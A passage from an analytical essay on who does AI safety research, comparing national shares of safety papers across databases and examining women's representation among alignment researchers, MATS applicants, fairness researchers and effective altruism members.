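Some of the decline is real, though. The growth rates in the latest release all use the same method, and the United States grew the most slowly of the top ten countries. If each country grew at a steady yearly rate, American researchers published a little over three times as many safety papers as Chinese researchers in 2019, but only about a fifth more in 2024. These ratios are rough because ETO warns that its two most recent years may be incomplete, and affiliations could be missing more often in some years than others. Other countries have been catching up, but the drop from 40% to 30% to 21% does not measure how fast.

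Measuring a trend properly would require applying one method to every year and excluding articles of unknown country from the total. ETO's *Documentation* for another of its datasets shows that this is feasible, because ETO offers the same AI safety labels for papers in OpenAlex, the database Jehn and colleagues used for catastrophic-risk research.

### AI safety and AI research as a whole

The United States' prominence in AI generally does not seem to explain its prominence in AI safety. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, American authors were on 18% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022, Chinese authors on 25% and European authors on 17%. For AI safety papers in the same years, the shares were 40%, 12% and 19%. The American share was more than twice as high in safety as in AI overall, and the Chinese share was about half as high. Both sets of figures come from the same database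 and use the same counting rule, so comparing them is much safer than comparing figures from different releases.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) found an even larger Chinese lead, using OpenAlex data and fractional counting. China had nearly 36% of AI publications in 2025, while the United States and the European Union together had less than 25%. Hung suggests that the American share has fallen partly because researchers have moved to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. That move would also lower the American share of safety papers, so it does not explain why countries' shares of safety research differ so much from their shares of other AI research.

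The contrast with some other parts of AI is smaller. In the 2019–2024 figures, 21% of papers on AI in medicine have American authors and 15% have Chinese authors. For research on autonomy, such as self-driving cars, the shares are 18% and 19%. American authors are somewhat more prominent in safety than in medical AI, and much more prominent than in autonomy. These comparisons are some evidence against the idea that AI safety simply took its geography from computer science, but they do not show what caused the difference. Chinese researchers might be less interested in safety, have less funding for it, or publish more of it in Chinese.

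### Why the combined share is 25% here and 60% in catastrophic-risk research

Much of the gap comes from what each count includes. The centres in Oxford and Cambridge that shaped catastrophic-risk research produce a lot of ethics, policy and speculation about society's future, which ETO's definition mostly excludes. ETO does include a lot of engineering research unrelated to extinction. The ten companies with the most AI safety articles in its data include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

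Language also affects which papers are counted. ETO counts a paper if it has an English abstract on almost any aspect of reliable AI. Jehn and colleagues searched for two English phrases, which is a stricter filter and favours authors who read the Oxford and Cambridge literature.

Missing country data probably explains another large part of the gap. In the illustration above, removing papers with no known country raised the American and British share from 25% to as much as 40%. If the 60% for catastrophic-risk research also excludes such papers, it is fairer to compare it with 40% than with 25%.

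*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, assigns each paper to the country of its first author, so the national shares add up to 100%. The United States has 48.7% of the papers and Britain about 7%, or roughly 55% together. China also has about 7%, and India about 3%. Bias falls within ETO's broad definition and is far from the subject of human extinction, yet the combined American and British share is close to the catastrophic-risk figure. A count can therefore come out near 60% without including any existential-risk research. However, the study covers only about 700 papers, and crediting only first authors could favour some countries.

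Americans took part in at least 21% of English-language research on making AI systems work reliably and without side effects, and in at least 30% of the widely cited papers. The 60% figure covers publications that use the vocabulary of existential and global catastrophic risk. Neither source shows where people work on preventing an AI catastrophe, because ETO's definition is too broad and the catastrophic-risk review includes too little technical work.

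### Counts with a narrower definition

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closer to addressing that question. Its classifier counts work on advanced AI models and misaligned behaviour as AI safety, and puts fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. Of the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, it labelled 2,328 as AI safety, fewer than 600 of them from before 2025. ETO's total for 2019–2024 is almost a hundred times larger, though ETO also covers many more venues.

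The conference study reports organisations but not countries. MATS, a research training programme based in Berkeley, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42), which has its headquarters in London. These organisations are based in North America and Britain, but they account for only a small part of the field. A search for known safety organisations and funders found a link in about 600 papers overall, and in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the established safety organisations, and without their countries the study cannot show whether they are more widely spread. The data are public, so someone could add the countries.

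The American share may be higher than academic databases suggest, because they leave out company reports and blog posts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from a sample of companies and universities, dividing credit for joint work. Companies produced 37% of the papers on safety and reliability, compared with 29% of all the generative AI papers. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so leaving out their reports and posts probably lowers the American share more in safety than in other parts of AI.

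In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of "responsible AI" papers at selected conferences, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), which takes its counts from Stanford University's annual AI Index. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the US count fell from 788 to 394. CIW, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls this a structural shift in research focus.

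That is hard to believe, because it would mean that American output halved in a year when the three conferences in the machine-learning study accepted 38% more papers and twice as many on safety. At least the American half of the swing is more likely due to a change in how the Index assigned papers to countries or topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that "persistent gaps in measurement" limit the chapter's discussion. The United States still has the most papers for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

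### Chinese safety research

The best evidence on narrowly defined safety work in China comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks Chinese research on the risks of the most advanced AI models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. Its July 2026 report put the monthly count at about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). By then there were 28 key groups, 20 at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

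Output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. Single months can be misleading because papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines, but bunching alone can't explain growth this large. China's share of the world total may not have risen as much, because the whole field grew. The number of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Chinese research may have grown only a little faster than the field. Calculating China's share would require applying Concordia AI's method to the United States and other countries.

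Work published only in Chinese is mostly missing from the international figures. ETO, like many other organisations outside China, has lost some of its access to Chinese journals. It warns users to treat its figures for China with particular care and not to draw firm conclusions from them about the country's total output. Adding the missing papers would raise China's share and lower the American and British shares by an unknown amount.

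Even with access to the journals, a keyword search could bring in papers on cybersecurity or on controlling what chatbots say about politics. The usual Chinese term for AI safety uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, cautions against assuming that Chinese officials and companies mean the same thing by the term as Western researchers do. Someone would have to read a sample and decide which papers count, as ETO's staff did in English.

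## Alignment researchers, programme applicants and the disciplines they come from

The country counts of AI safety papers leave out gender, so most of the evidence on women in the field comes from surveys and from applications to training programmes. In a 2024 survey of alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Women made up 31% of applicants to MATS, the Berkeley training programme, in summer 2026. People often attribute such figures to the disciplines the field recruits from, since women are already scarce in computer science and physics. By a rough calculation, the disciplines could account for the share of women among MATS applicants, but probably not for the lower share in the survey.

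### A survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that 84% of them were male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. If all the other respondents were women, the ratio would be about five to one, so both figures can be true only if some respondents were neither men nor women, or did not give a gender. In a sample of 125, the two figures imply 105 men, about 12 women and about 8 others.

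Nearly all the respondents found the survey through a LessWrong post that linked to a Google form. AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent currently funded to do alignment work. The donations came to $3,720, which implies that about three quarters of the sample qualified. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30. One reader suspected that the survey had mainly reached junior people with time to spare, and the team replied that about 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year.

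That reply deals with seniority, but the gender ratio has a different weakness because all the respondents came from one website. If women in the field were half as likely as men to see the post and answer it, a ratio of nine men to one woman in the sample would correspond to 4.5 to one in the field, or 18% women instead of 10%. Nobody knows whether they were less likely to do so. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, 12 women among 117 men and women would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 17%.

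The survey included too few women to support much finer analysis. The ratio of men to women seemed closer to five to one among people with less than six months' experience, which could mean that newer entrants include more women, but this depends on a handful of people. Women were slightly less likely than men to think that alignment research requires a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and recommend follow-up studies.

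### What applicants want to study

MATS has shared figures comparing the percentages of men and women interested in each research topic, based on 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave their gender. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, leaned furthest towards men. AI governance leaned furthest towards women, and cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, also leaned towards women.

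A larger share of women than men can be interested in a topic even when most of the people interested in it are men, because more men applied. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 540 men and 180 women applied, and 35% of the men and 50% of the women were interested in governance, the topic women favour most. That would be 189 men and 90 women, so about two thirds of those interested would be men.

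MATS suggested that the pattern might come from the applicants' disciplines. It estimated that roughly 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, as are 60% in mathematics, while 60% in the humanities are women. These figures appear to describe the disciplines in general, not the applicants' own degrees. They are consistent with the suggestion, since interpretability is close to software engineering and governance is closer to the humanities. A proper test would compare men and women with the same degree. If male and female computer scientists chose governance equally often, discipline would explain the pattern, but a difference between them would need another explanation.

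The topics on offer also affect who applies. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in AI governance. If women in general prefer governance, this change could bring in more of them even if the field kept recruiting from the same disciplines in the same proportions.

### Applications and admissions up to 2026

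MATS is a significant route into AI-safety research. According to its website, 75% of people who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its applicants are therefore a reasonable guide to who will soon enter the field, at least on the technical side.

The best recent data are in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers four cohorts, the last in summer 2026. It counts the applicants of each gender who passed the mentors' bar, meaning mentors judged them good enough for the programme. For the first two cohorts, MATS had to use a proxy for that judgement. The percentages below come from these counts and exclude people of unknown gender.

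| Cohort | Applicants | Women among applicants | Passed the bar | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 47 | 30% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 56 | 21% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 68 | 31% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 107 | 28% |
| All four | 3,435 | 29% | 278 | 28% |

Women's share of applicants rose by seven percentage points over the four cohorts, which is too much to attribute to chance. MATS says it can't tell whether its own efforts or a change in the pool of interested people caused the rise. Women's share of those who passed varied with no clear trend, as one would expect with only 12 to 30 women in each group.

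Over the four cohorts, mentors passed 8.2% of the men who applied and 7.8% of the women. This is evidence against a strong bias at admission, though a moderate one could be hard to detect. With this many applicants, women's underlying pass rate might be anywhere from a little over two percentage points lower than men's to one and a half points higher. Similar pass rates would also mask bias if the women who applied were better qualified on average than the men.

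An applicant's chance of success also depends on the track they choose. In summer 2026, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. The offer rate was 6.4% for applicants who chose the empirical track, which covers most hands-on work with models, and 3.8% for those who chose policy and strategy. If women still lean towards governance, they would have a slightly lower success rate overall even if every track treated men and women identically. Either this or chance may account for some of the gap in that cohort, when 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men passed.

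Selection criteria could also affect the gender balance. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that in three earlier cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who would pass but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the same people's work. If men arrive with more programming practice, a test like this could reduce the number of women admitted without selecting better researchers. However, the finding is limited because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom presumably scored well, and a relation is hard to detect within a narrow range of scores. The argument also depends on women scoring lower than men, which may not be the case.

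Missing data is a bigger problem for all these figures. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications in summer 2026, so gender is unknown for 837 of them, or 38%. Women would be 19% of applicants if all 837 were men, and 57% if all were women. Neither extreme is likely, but the 31% relies on people who gave their gender being similar to those who didn't.

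### From applicants to staff

Women are about 29% of MATS applicants and 28% of those who pass, but only about 10% of the researchers AE Studio surveyed. The gap could exist even if no women had left the field, because the figures cover different people at different dates. AE Studio surveyed people in early 2024, most of whom entered the field before the recent rise in applications from women. If a field of 100 researchers, 10 of them women, takes in 50 newcomers of whom 28% are women, it will have 24 women among 150 people, or 16%. The share of women among established staff will take years to reflect the share among newcomers.

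Staff figures fall between the two. In Futerman's 2023 count, women made up 17% of staff at four existential-risk organisations. More recent data cover AI companies in general. LinkedIn found that women took 26% of new AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of other jobs (HR Brew, *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*). In the same study, women were 18% of new hires with the title Member of Technical Staff (Electronic Specifier, *What price do we pay if women aren’t helping to build AI?*). Leading AI companies give this title to many of their researchers and engineers, including people who work on safety, so 18% is probably the better comparison for technical safety staff.

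### Calculating what the disciplines would produce

The claim that the field inherits its gender gap implies a number. Multiply each feeder discipline's share of the field's members by women's share of that discipline, and add up the results:

*E* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *w* is a discipline's weight, the fraction of the field's members who trained in it, and *f* is the fraction of people in that discipline who are women. The weights add up to 1. *E* is the share of women the field would have if it drew men and women from each discipline in proportion to their numbers there. If the observed share is *O*, the mix of disciplines does not explain the difference *O* − *E*.

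This example uses MATS's rough figures for four disciplines as values of *f*, with invented weights. The first set of weights describes a field made up mostly of programmers, and the second moves 20% of the members from software engineering to the humanities.

| Discipline | Women in the discipline | Weight, technical mix | Contribution | Weight, broader mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
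| Software engineering | 20% | 70% | 14 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Physics | 20% | 10% | 2 points | 10% | 2 points |
| Mathematics | 40% | 15% | 6 points | 15% | 6 points |
| Humanities | 60% | 5% | 3 points | 25% | 15 points |
| Expected share of women | | | 25% | | 33% |

Women are 29% of MATS applicants, four percentage points above the share expected from the technical mix of disciplines and four below the share expected from the broader mix. Whether the programme attracts more or fewer women than its disciplines would supply therefore depends on how those disciplines are weighted. The technical mix probably fits MATS better, since 76% of summer 2026 applicants picked the empirical track and 20% picked policy and strategy. But applicants could pick several tracks, and their tracks may not match their degrees.

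The AE Studio survey gives a clearer result. Women were about 10% of its respondents, or 16% if everyone who wasn't a man is counted as a woman. Both figures are below 20%, the lowest share that MATS's percentages allow however the disciplines are weighted, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component. Either the field has a smaller share of women than its disciplines would supply, or the survey missed many women, or MATS's percentages are too high for the people who become alignment researchers.

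### Better baselines for AI, computer science and philosophy

MATS's percentages look too high in places. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) counts first authors of journal articles in Britain's national assessment of university research. It uses the same method for every discipline, which makes comparisons between disciplines safer.

| Discipline | Articles with a woman as first author | Articles with a man as first author | Women's share |
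|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 420 | 2,139 | 16% |
| Physics | 584 | 2,573 | 18% |
| Computer science | 546 | 2,391 | 19% |
| Economics | 128 | 490 | 21% |
| Engineering | 2,103 | 7,620 | 22% |
| Politics | 671 | 1,186 | 36% |
| Law | 667 | 718 | 48% |
| Psychology | 3,541 | 3,545 | 50% |

The figures for computer science and physics are close to MATS's 20%. In mathematics, women are 16% of first authors, far below MATS's 40%, which may describe students. For software engineering, *Diversity in Software Engineering Conferences and Journals* (2023) reports that 74% to 76% of authors were men, so about a quarter were women, slightly above MATS's figure.

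MATS's figure of 60% women in the humanities is the most misleading one for existential-risk work, because the humanities scholars in that field tend to be philosophers. Surveys of philosophy departments in Britain and the United States have generally found that women make up between a quarter and a third of academic staff, about half the MATS figure.

Women's share of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers about 78,000 people with AI-related tags on Google Scholar and at least 100 citations. Women were 18% of those whose gender the team could infer, with 27% in natural language processing, 16% in computer vision and 13% in robotics. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2021) found that women were 27% of 114,371 people who published AI papers from 2000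 to 2019. It counted anyone whose paper mentioned AI, machine learning or deep learning in its title, abstract or keywords, including people from other fields who only use the methods. Women were 34% of a still broader group, American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited by WomenTech Network. The 18% figure is a better comparison for alignment researchers than the other two because it covers people who specialise in AI research and have some standing in it.

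The 18% figure is uncertain because Ding and colleagues could not classify half of the names, so the true share could in principle lie anywhere between 9% and 59%. They point out that the unclassified researchers have similar citation counts to the classified ones and started publishing at about the same time, but this doesn't show that their gender balance is similar. Still, 18% is plausible given that women had on average received fewer than 18% of North American doctorates in AI over the previous decade, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

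The shortage of women also exists outside rich English-speaking countries. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that women were 13.9% of first authors whose gender could be classified at Brazil's main AI conference from 2015 to 2025. The yearly figure ranged from 8% to 22% with no steady rise, and in 2025 it was 11%.

The same invented weights give a lower result when applied to these researcher baselines, with 30% for philosophy in place of the humanities.

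| Values used for women's share of each discipline | Technical mix | Broader mix |
|---|---|---|
| MATS's rough figures | 25% | 33% |
| Shares among researchers | 19% | 21% |

Women now make up 29% of MATS applicants, well above the expected share under either mix. But published researchers are the wrong comparison for many applicants, because 35% of those in cohort 9 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and 36% had a master's, according to MATS. Women's share is usually higher among students than among established researchers, so the right baseline for applicants probably lies between the two rows. There is therefore little sign at the application stage of a shortage of women beyond what the disciplines would produce. Women's share of authors on global catastrophic risk, roughly 25%, is also within the range in the table.

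The share of women in the AE Studio survey is still below 18%. If women made up 18% of the people the survey could have reached, a random sample of 117 would include 12 or fewer women only about 2% of the time. But the sample was not random, and the shortfall would disappear if women were half as likely as men to respond. The survey is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that established alignment researchers are more heavily male than AI researchers in general.

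### Fairness and ethics research

Research on AI fairness and ethics draws on much of the same technical training as AI safety but has a higher share of women. This suggests that the gender balance of the disciplines researchers come from does not fully explain the imbalance in AI safety.

The clearest figures come from Tint's study of leading authors in language-processing research. Women were 35% of the 150 authors in fairness, bias and ethics, and 18% of the 600 in the 12 other topics. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the discipline as a whole, *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that women were 22% of last authors across 15,337 papers. The last author is usually the senior researcher.

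The topics do not divide neatly into two groups, however. Women made up 40% of authors in question answering, which has no special connection to fairness. That was the same share as in bias and higher than in fairness (30%) or ethics (34%). In speech recognition, the share was 8%. Each topic had 50 authors, so question answering had 20 women and speech recognition had 4. Tint explains the concentration in fairness partly by self-selection, since people affected by a lack of diversity have more reason to study it. Self-selection can't explain the share in question answering, which might instead be due to a few senior women who hire and train others, or to the topic's links with linguistics.

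Geography followed a different pattern. North American institutions employed 48% of the leading fairness authors and 40% of the others, while Asian institutions employed 10% and 27%. Fairness research has a better gender balance than AI safety, but it too has a large North American presence and a small Asian one, so progress on gender balance evidently need not bring progress on geographic balance, or the reverse.

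*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people involved in the main conference on algorithmic fairness. About 75% claimed expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. These figures are rough because only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied.

Even so, they allow an estimate of how much of the difference training could explain. Suppose women are 19% of people with technical training and 50% of those from the humanities and social sciences, a high figure given the 36% in politics. The expected share of women is then 31% if everyone who claimed expertise in the humanities or social sciences is counted in the second group, and about 27% if those who also claimed technical expertise are counted in the first. The observed share among Tint's fairness authors was 35%. On these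 assumptions, a different mix of disciplines would explain between half and three quarters of the difference between fairness and a purely technical field. The rest would have other causes, such as which topics women with technical training choose or where they feel welcome.

The calculation combines two different groups of people, so it is only indicative. It suggests that people who cite fairness research as proof that AI safety could easily recruit more women are partly right. Fairness research has more women partly because it has more social scientists, whom AI safety could also recruit.

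Women's share of authors varies similarly across computer security. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) found that women were 35% of authors at a conference on usable security, which studies how people deal with passwords, warnings and privacy settings, and 13% at one on financial cryptography. By 2023 women's share had reached 46% at the usable security conference, while it stayed below 20% throughout at the financial cryptography one. The World Economic Forum's *AI is showing signs of serious pro-male bias, study finds* (2019) reports that, in British research on machine learning and the social side of computing, papers with at least one female author more often used terms such as "fairness" and "health". Both patterns fit the MATS applicants, among whom women leaned towards governance and men towards interpretability.

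Researchers could use public data to compare the share of women in AI safety and AI ethics research. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They found that ethics papers concentrate on injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety papers concentrate on anticipating risks from what AI systems will be able to do. Both groups share concerns about transparency and weak governance. Matching the papers to their authors would allow a comparison of the two groups overall, and then within the shared topics, where differences in subject matter would affect the result less.

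### What a match with the baseline would leave open

If better data showed that AI safety had the share of women expected from the disciplines it draws on, that would suggest that the largest losses happen before people reach the field, but it would not explain them. For science generally, Hajibabaei and colleagues list many of the causes already suggested for existential-risk research, along with differences in preferences. They note that researchers still don't know how much each one matters. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of people who work in AI, puts more weight on everyday slights and a weak sense of belonging, which it links to poor retention.

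These explanations have different implications for AI safety even if they produce the same baseline. If women avoid computer science because of its workplace culture, a safety organisation with a better culture could exceed 19% women among the computer scientists it recruits. If girls come to prefer other subjects at school, the organisation would have to recruit from those subjects or wait for more women to enter computer science. Many safety researchers also work at the companies and universities that make up the AI field, so their employers' hiring partly determines the baseline.

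The weights are also partly a choice. In the worked example, moving 20% of the members from software engineering to the humanities raised the expected share of women by eight percentage points, with no change in how any discipline treats women. Explaining that AI safety is male because it hires programmers therefore describes a hiring policy. That policy may be a good one if the work really needs programmers, but the gender balance of computer science is not evidence of whether it does.

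A match could also conceal differences that cancel out. Let *s* be women's share of the field's members from a given discipline. Then

*O* − *E* = *w*₁(*s*₁ − *f*₁) + *w*₂(*s*₂ − *f*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*s*ₙ − *f*ₙ),

which can be zero even when none of the terms is. Take a field that recruits half its members from software engineering, where 20% are women, and half from the humanities, where 60% are. The expected share is 40%. If women are 10% of its engineers and 70% of its humanities scholars, the observed share is also 40%, although the field has only half as many female engineers as it should. The same can happen with kinds of work within one discipline. In British universities, women are 38% of the named contributors to research that departments submit as evidence of impact outside academia, but 34% of the authors of submitted publications, according to *Gender and the Production of Research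 Impact*. In 21 of 34 subject areas their share was higher for impact than for publications, so the mix of subjects can't be the whole reason.

Survey evidence from the general public complicates another common explanation, that women are less interested in AI safety. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, in which women trusted AI less than men did and more often associated it with worry and anxiety. Employed women also reported less access than men to AI training, mentoring and encouragement to use AI at work. If concern about AI were enough to bring people into safety research, women should make up a larger share of that field than of the rest of AI. The survey makes it harder to argue that women stay out of AI safety because they are unconcerned about AI, although worry about AI in daily life is different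 from an interest in alignment research, and the general public is a poor guide to the views of computer science graduates.

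## Who joins effective altruism and who stays

Many people come to existential-risk and AI-safety work through effective altruism (EA), so the movement's membership affects who is available to do it. In the 2024 EA Survey, the main survey of the movement's members, 26% of respondents were women, about the same share as in 2017. Attendance records from a local group in London suggest that EA there had more trouble keeping women than attracting them. Women and men came to a first event in nearly equal numbers, but women were about a third less likely to return. Surveys give little support to one explanation for the gap, that women care less about the risks the field studies.

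### How the movement's membership affects the field

EA's gender balance affects the field in proportion to the share of researchers who come from EA, and there is no reliable figure for that share. For example, if half of new researchers come through EA and 20% of them are women, compared with 30% of the other half, women make up 25% of all new researchers. Raising the figure for EA from 20% to 30% would increase women's share of all new researchers by five percentage points. If only a tenth of new researchers came through EA, the same improvement would add one point.

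Many EA members also care most about causes outside the field. In 2024, 30% of survey respondents rated global health and poverty a top priority, compared with 35% for AI risk.

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, doesn't know how well respondents represent the movement, because nobody knows the movement's composition. It suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. Such a gap would matter less here than in a study of the whole movement, because engaged members are more likely to take jobs in existential-risk or AI-safety research. Among highly engaged respondents, 42% said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 12% of less engaged ones.

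### The EA Survey from 2014 to 2024

| Year | People who gave a gender | Men | Women | Non-binary or self-described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 4.5% |
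| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 4.9% |

Women's share rose until 2018 and has since fluctuated between 26% and 30%. Over the decade, men's share fell by seven percentage points, but women's rose by only about four. The share of people who are non-binary or describe their gender in another way rose by about three.

The drop from 29.3% to 26.3% between 2022 and 2024 is a little larger than chance would usually produce in random samples. But these samples aren't random, and the number of people answering the gender question fell by 41%. A change in who responded could easily have moved the figure by three points.

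### Better recruitment or higher attrition

In both 2022 and 2024, women made up a larger share of respondents who had joined EA recently than of those who had joined years earlier. This could be because EA has started recruiting a larger proportion of women, or because it has always recruited the same proportion and women have left faster than men.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people joined in 2016 and another 200 in 2022. By 2024 half of the 2016 group has left, and everyone from 2022 is still there.

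| Explanation | Joined in 2016 | Left by 2024 | Remaining from 2016 | Joined in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA recruits more women than it used to | 50 women, 150 men | 25 women, 75 men | 25 women, 75 men | 70 women, 130 men |
| Women leave faster than men | 70 women, 130 men | 45 women, 55 men | 25 women, 75 men | 70 women, 130 men |

Under either explanation, a 2024 survey would find 25% women in the older group and 35% in the newer one. A single survey cannot show which explanation is correct, because it does not include people who left.

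Women's overall share has stayed flat since 2018, which is weak evidence that women who joined EA earlier have been leaving at a higher rate than men. If EA had recruited a growing share of women and kept them as well as it keeps men, their overall share should have risen over six years. The evidence is weak because the mix of survey respondents has also changed. For example, undergraduates fell from 18% of respondents in 2020 to 9% in 2024.

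In the 2024 survey, men also rated themselves slightly more likely than other respondents did to be involved in EA in three years' time. On a seven-point scale, men averaged 5.58 and everyone else 5.41, and the difference remained after the analysts controlled for how engaged people were. Everyone who answered was still in the movement, so the results exclude people who had already left.

A better test would follow one intake through successive surveys. If women made up 35% of 2016 joiners in the 2018 survey but 25% in the 2024 survey, the likely cause would be that women had left at a higher rate than men, unless women who stayed had stopped answering. *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology* (2025) took a similar approach, tracing researchers' careers through their publications, and attributed gender inequality in the discipline more to differences in who stays than to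 recruitment. Rethink Priorities has used a rough version of the method for EA as a whole, comparing how many people from each joining year still take the survey. It estimated that about 60% of members are still around after four or five years. Doing the same calculation separately for men and women would show whether women leave faster. The survey team said in its 2024 results that it would look at this in a later post.

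### From membership to research careers

Women in EA are less likely than men to aim for a research career. In 2024, 20.2% of men and 14% of women named research as their main career strategy. The last column below applies percentages like these to the 1,318 men and 504 women in the survey.

| Main career strategy | Men who chose it | Women who chose it | Women's share of the men and women who chose it |
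|---|---|---|---|
| Earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18% |
| Research | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21% |
| Community building | 5.0% | 8.5% | 39% |
| Building skills to run organisations | 7.8% | 13.0% | 39% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% | 41% |

For research, the percentages imply about 266 men and 71 women, so women are 21% of the two groups combined. The comparable figure for the whole survey is 28%, women's share of men and women, because the 26% figure also includes non-binary and self-described respondents in its denominator. Career choice therefore lowers women's share by about seven points.

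Some respondents may have skipped the career question. Women's 21% share of would-be researchers would not change if men and women skipped it equally often, and would fall to 19% if a tenth of the women and none of the men did. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty, since even a random sample with 337 would-be researchers would be compatible with a true share of about 17% to 25%.

The figure covers research on any subject, including animal welfare and global health, and it records people's strategies rather than their jobs. Still, it is consistent with Futerman's count at the Cambridge centre, where women's share was also lower among researchers than among all staff. An organisation or movement can therefore have a noticeably higher share of women than its researchers do. The survey does not explain the difference. Women may prefer other work, have degrees that lead to it, or expect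 a worse reception as researchers.

### First visits and return visits in London

EA London, the local effective altruism group, recorded who came to its events between June 2016 and March 2018. Unusually, the records include people who tried EA once and never came back. A regular attendee gives the counts in a forum post, *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*

| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
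|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 473 | 481 | 50% |
| 2–3 | 114 | 83 | 42% |
| 4–6 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| 7–19 | 33 | 8 | 20% |
| 20 or more | 11 | 4 | 27% |
| Everyone | 681 | 601 | 47% |

Of the 681 men, 208 (31%) came to at least one more event, compared with 120 (20%) of the 601 women. Among those who returned, 45% of the men and 31% of the women attended four or more events. Women made up 47% of everyone who came, 37% of those who came at least twice, and 28% of those who came at least four times. With this many people, chance is a very unlikely explanation for these differences.

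The start date of the records could exaggerate the difference, but it could hardly account for the whole gap. The records begin in June 2016, so a man who had already been coming for years appears as a newcomer who returned, and EA London's long-standing members may have been mostly men. But for men's return rate to match women's, about 90 of the returning men and none of the returning women would have to be old regulars, and only 94 men in total came to four or more events.

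Women arriving later than men probably doesn't explain the gap in return rates. People who first came in early 2018 had little time to return, but women's share of attendance fell from 51% in 2016 to about 40% afterwards. The organisers used software to guess gender from names and corrected some guesses by hand. Errors unrelated to attendance would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Women's share of attendance also varied by type of event. It was 49% at talks, reading groups and other non-social events, and 35% at socials, which were mainly monthly pub evenings. These percentages count visits rather than people, so a few men who came every month could lower women's share considerably, and a group of heavily involved men did attend the pub socials regularly.

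It is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere, because the records cover one city almost a decade ago. Someone who stops going to events may also still donate, read the forum or take a job in the field. Women made up 28% of people who came to four or more events, the same as their share of the men and women in the 2024 survey. This may be a coincidence, but a survey that mostly reaches committed members could give that figure even if newcomers were evenly split.

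### Could disciplines explain the return visits?

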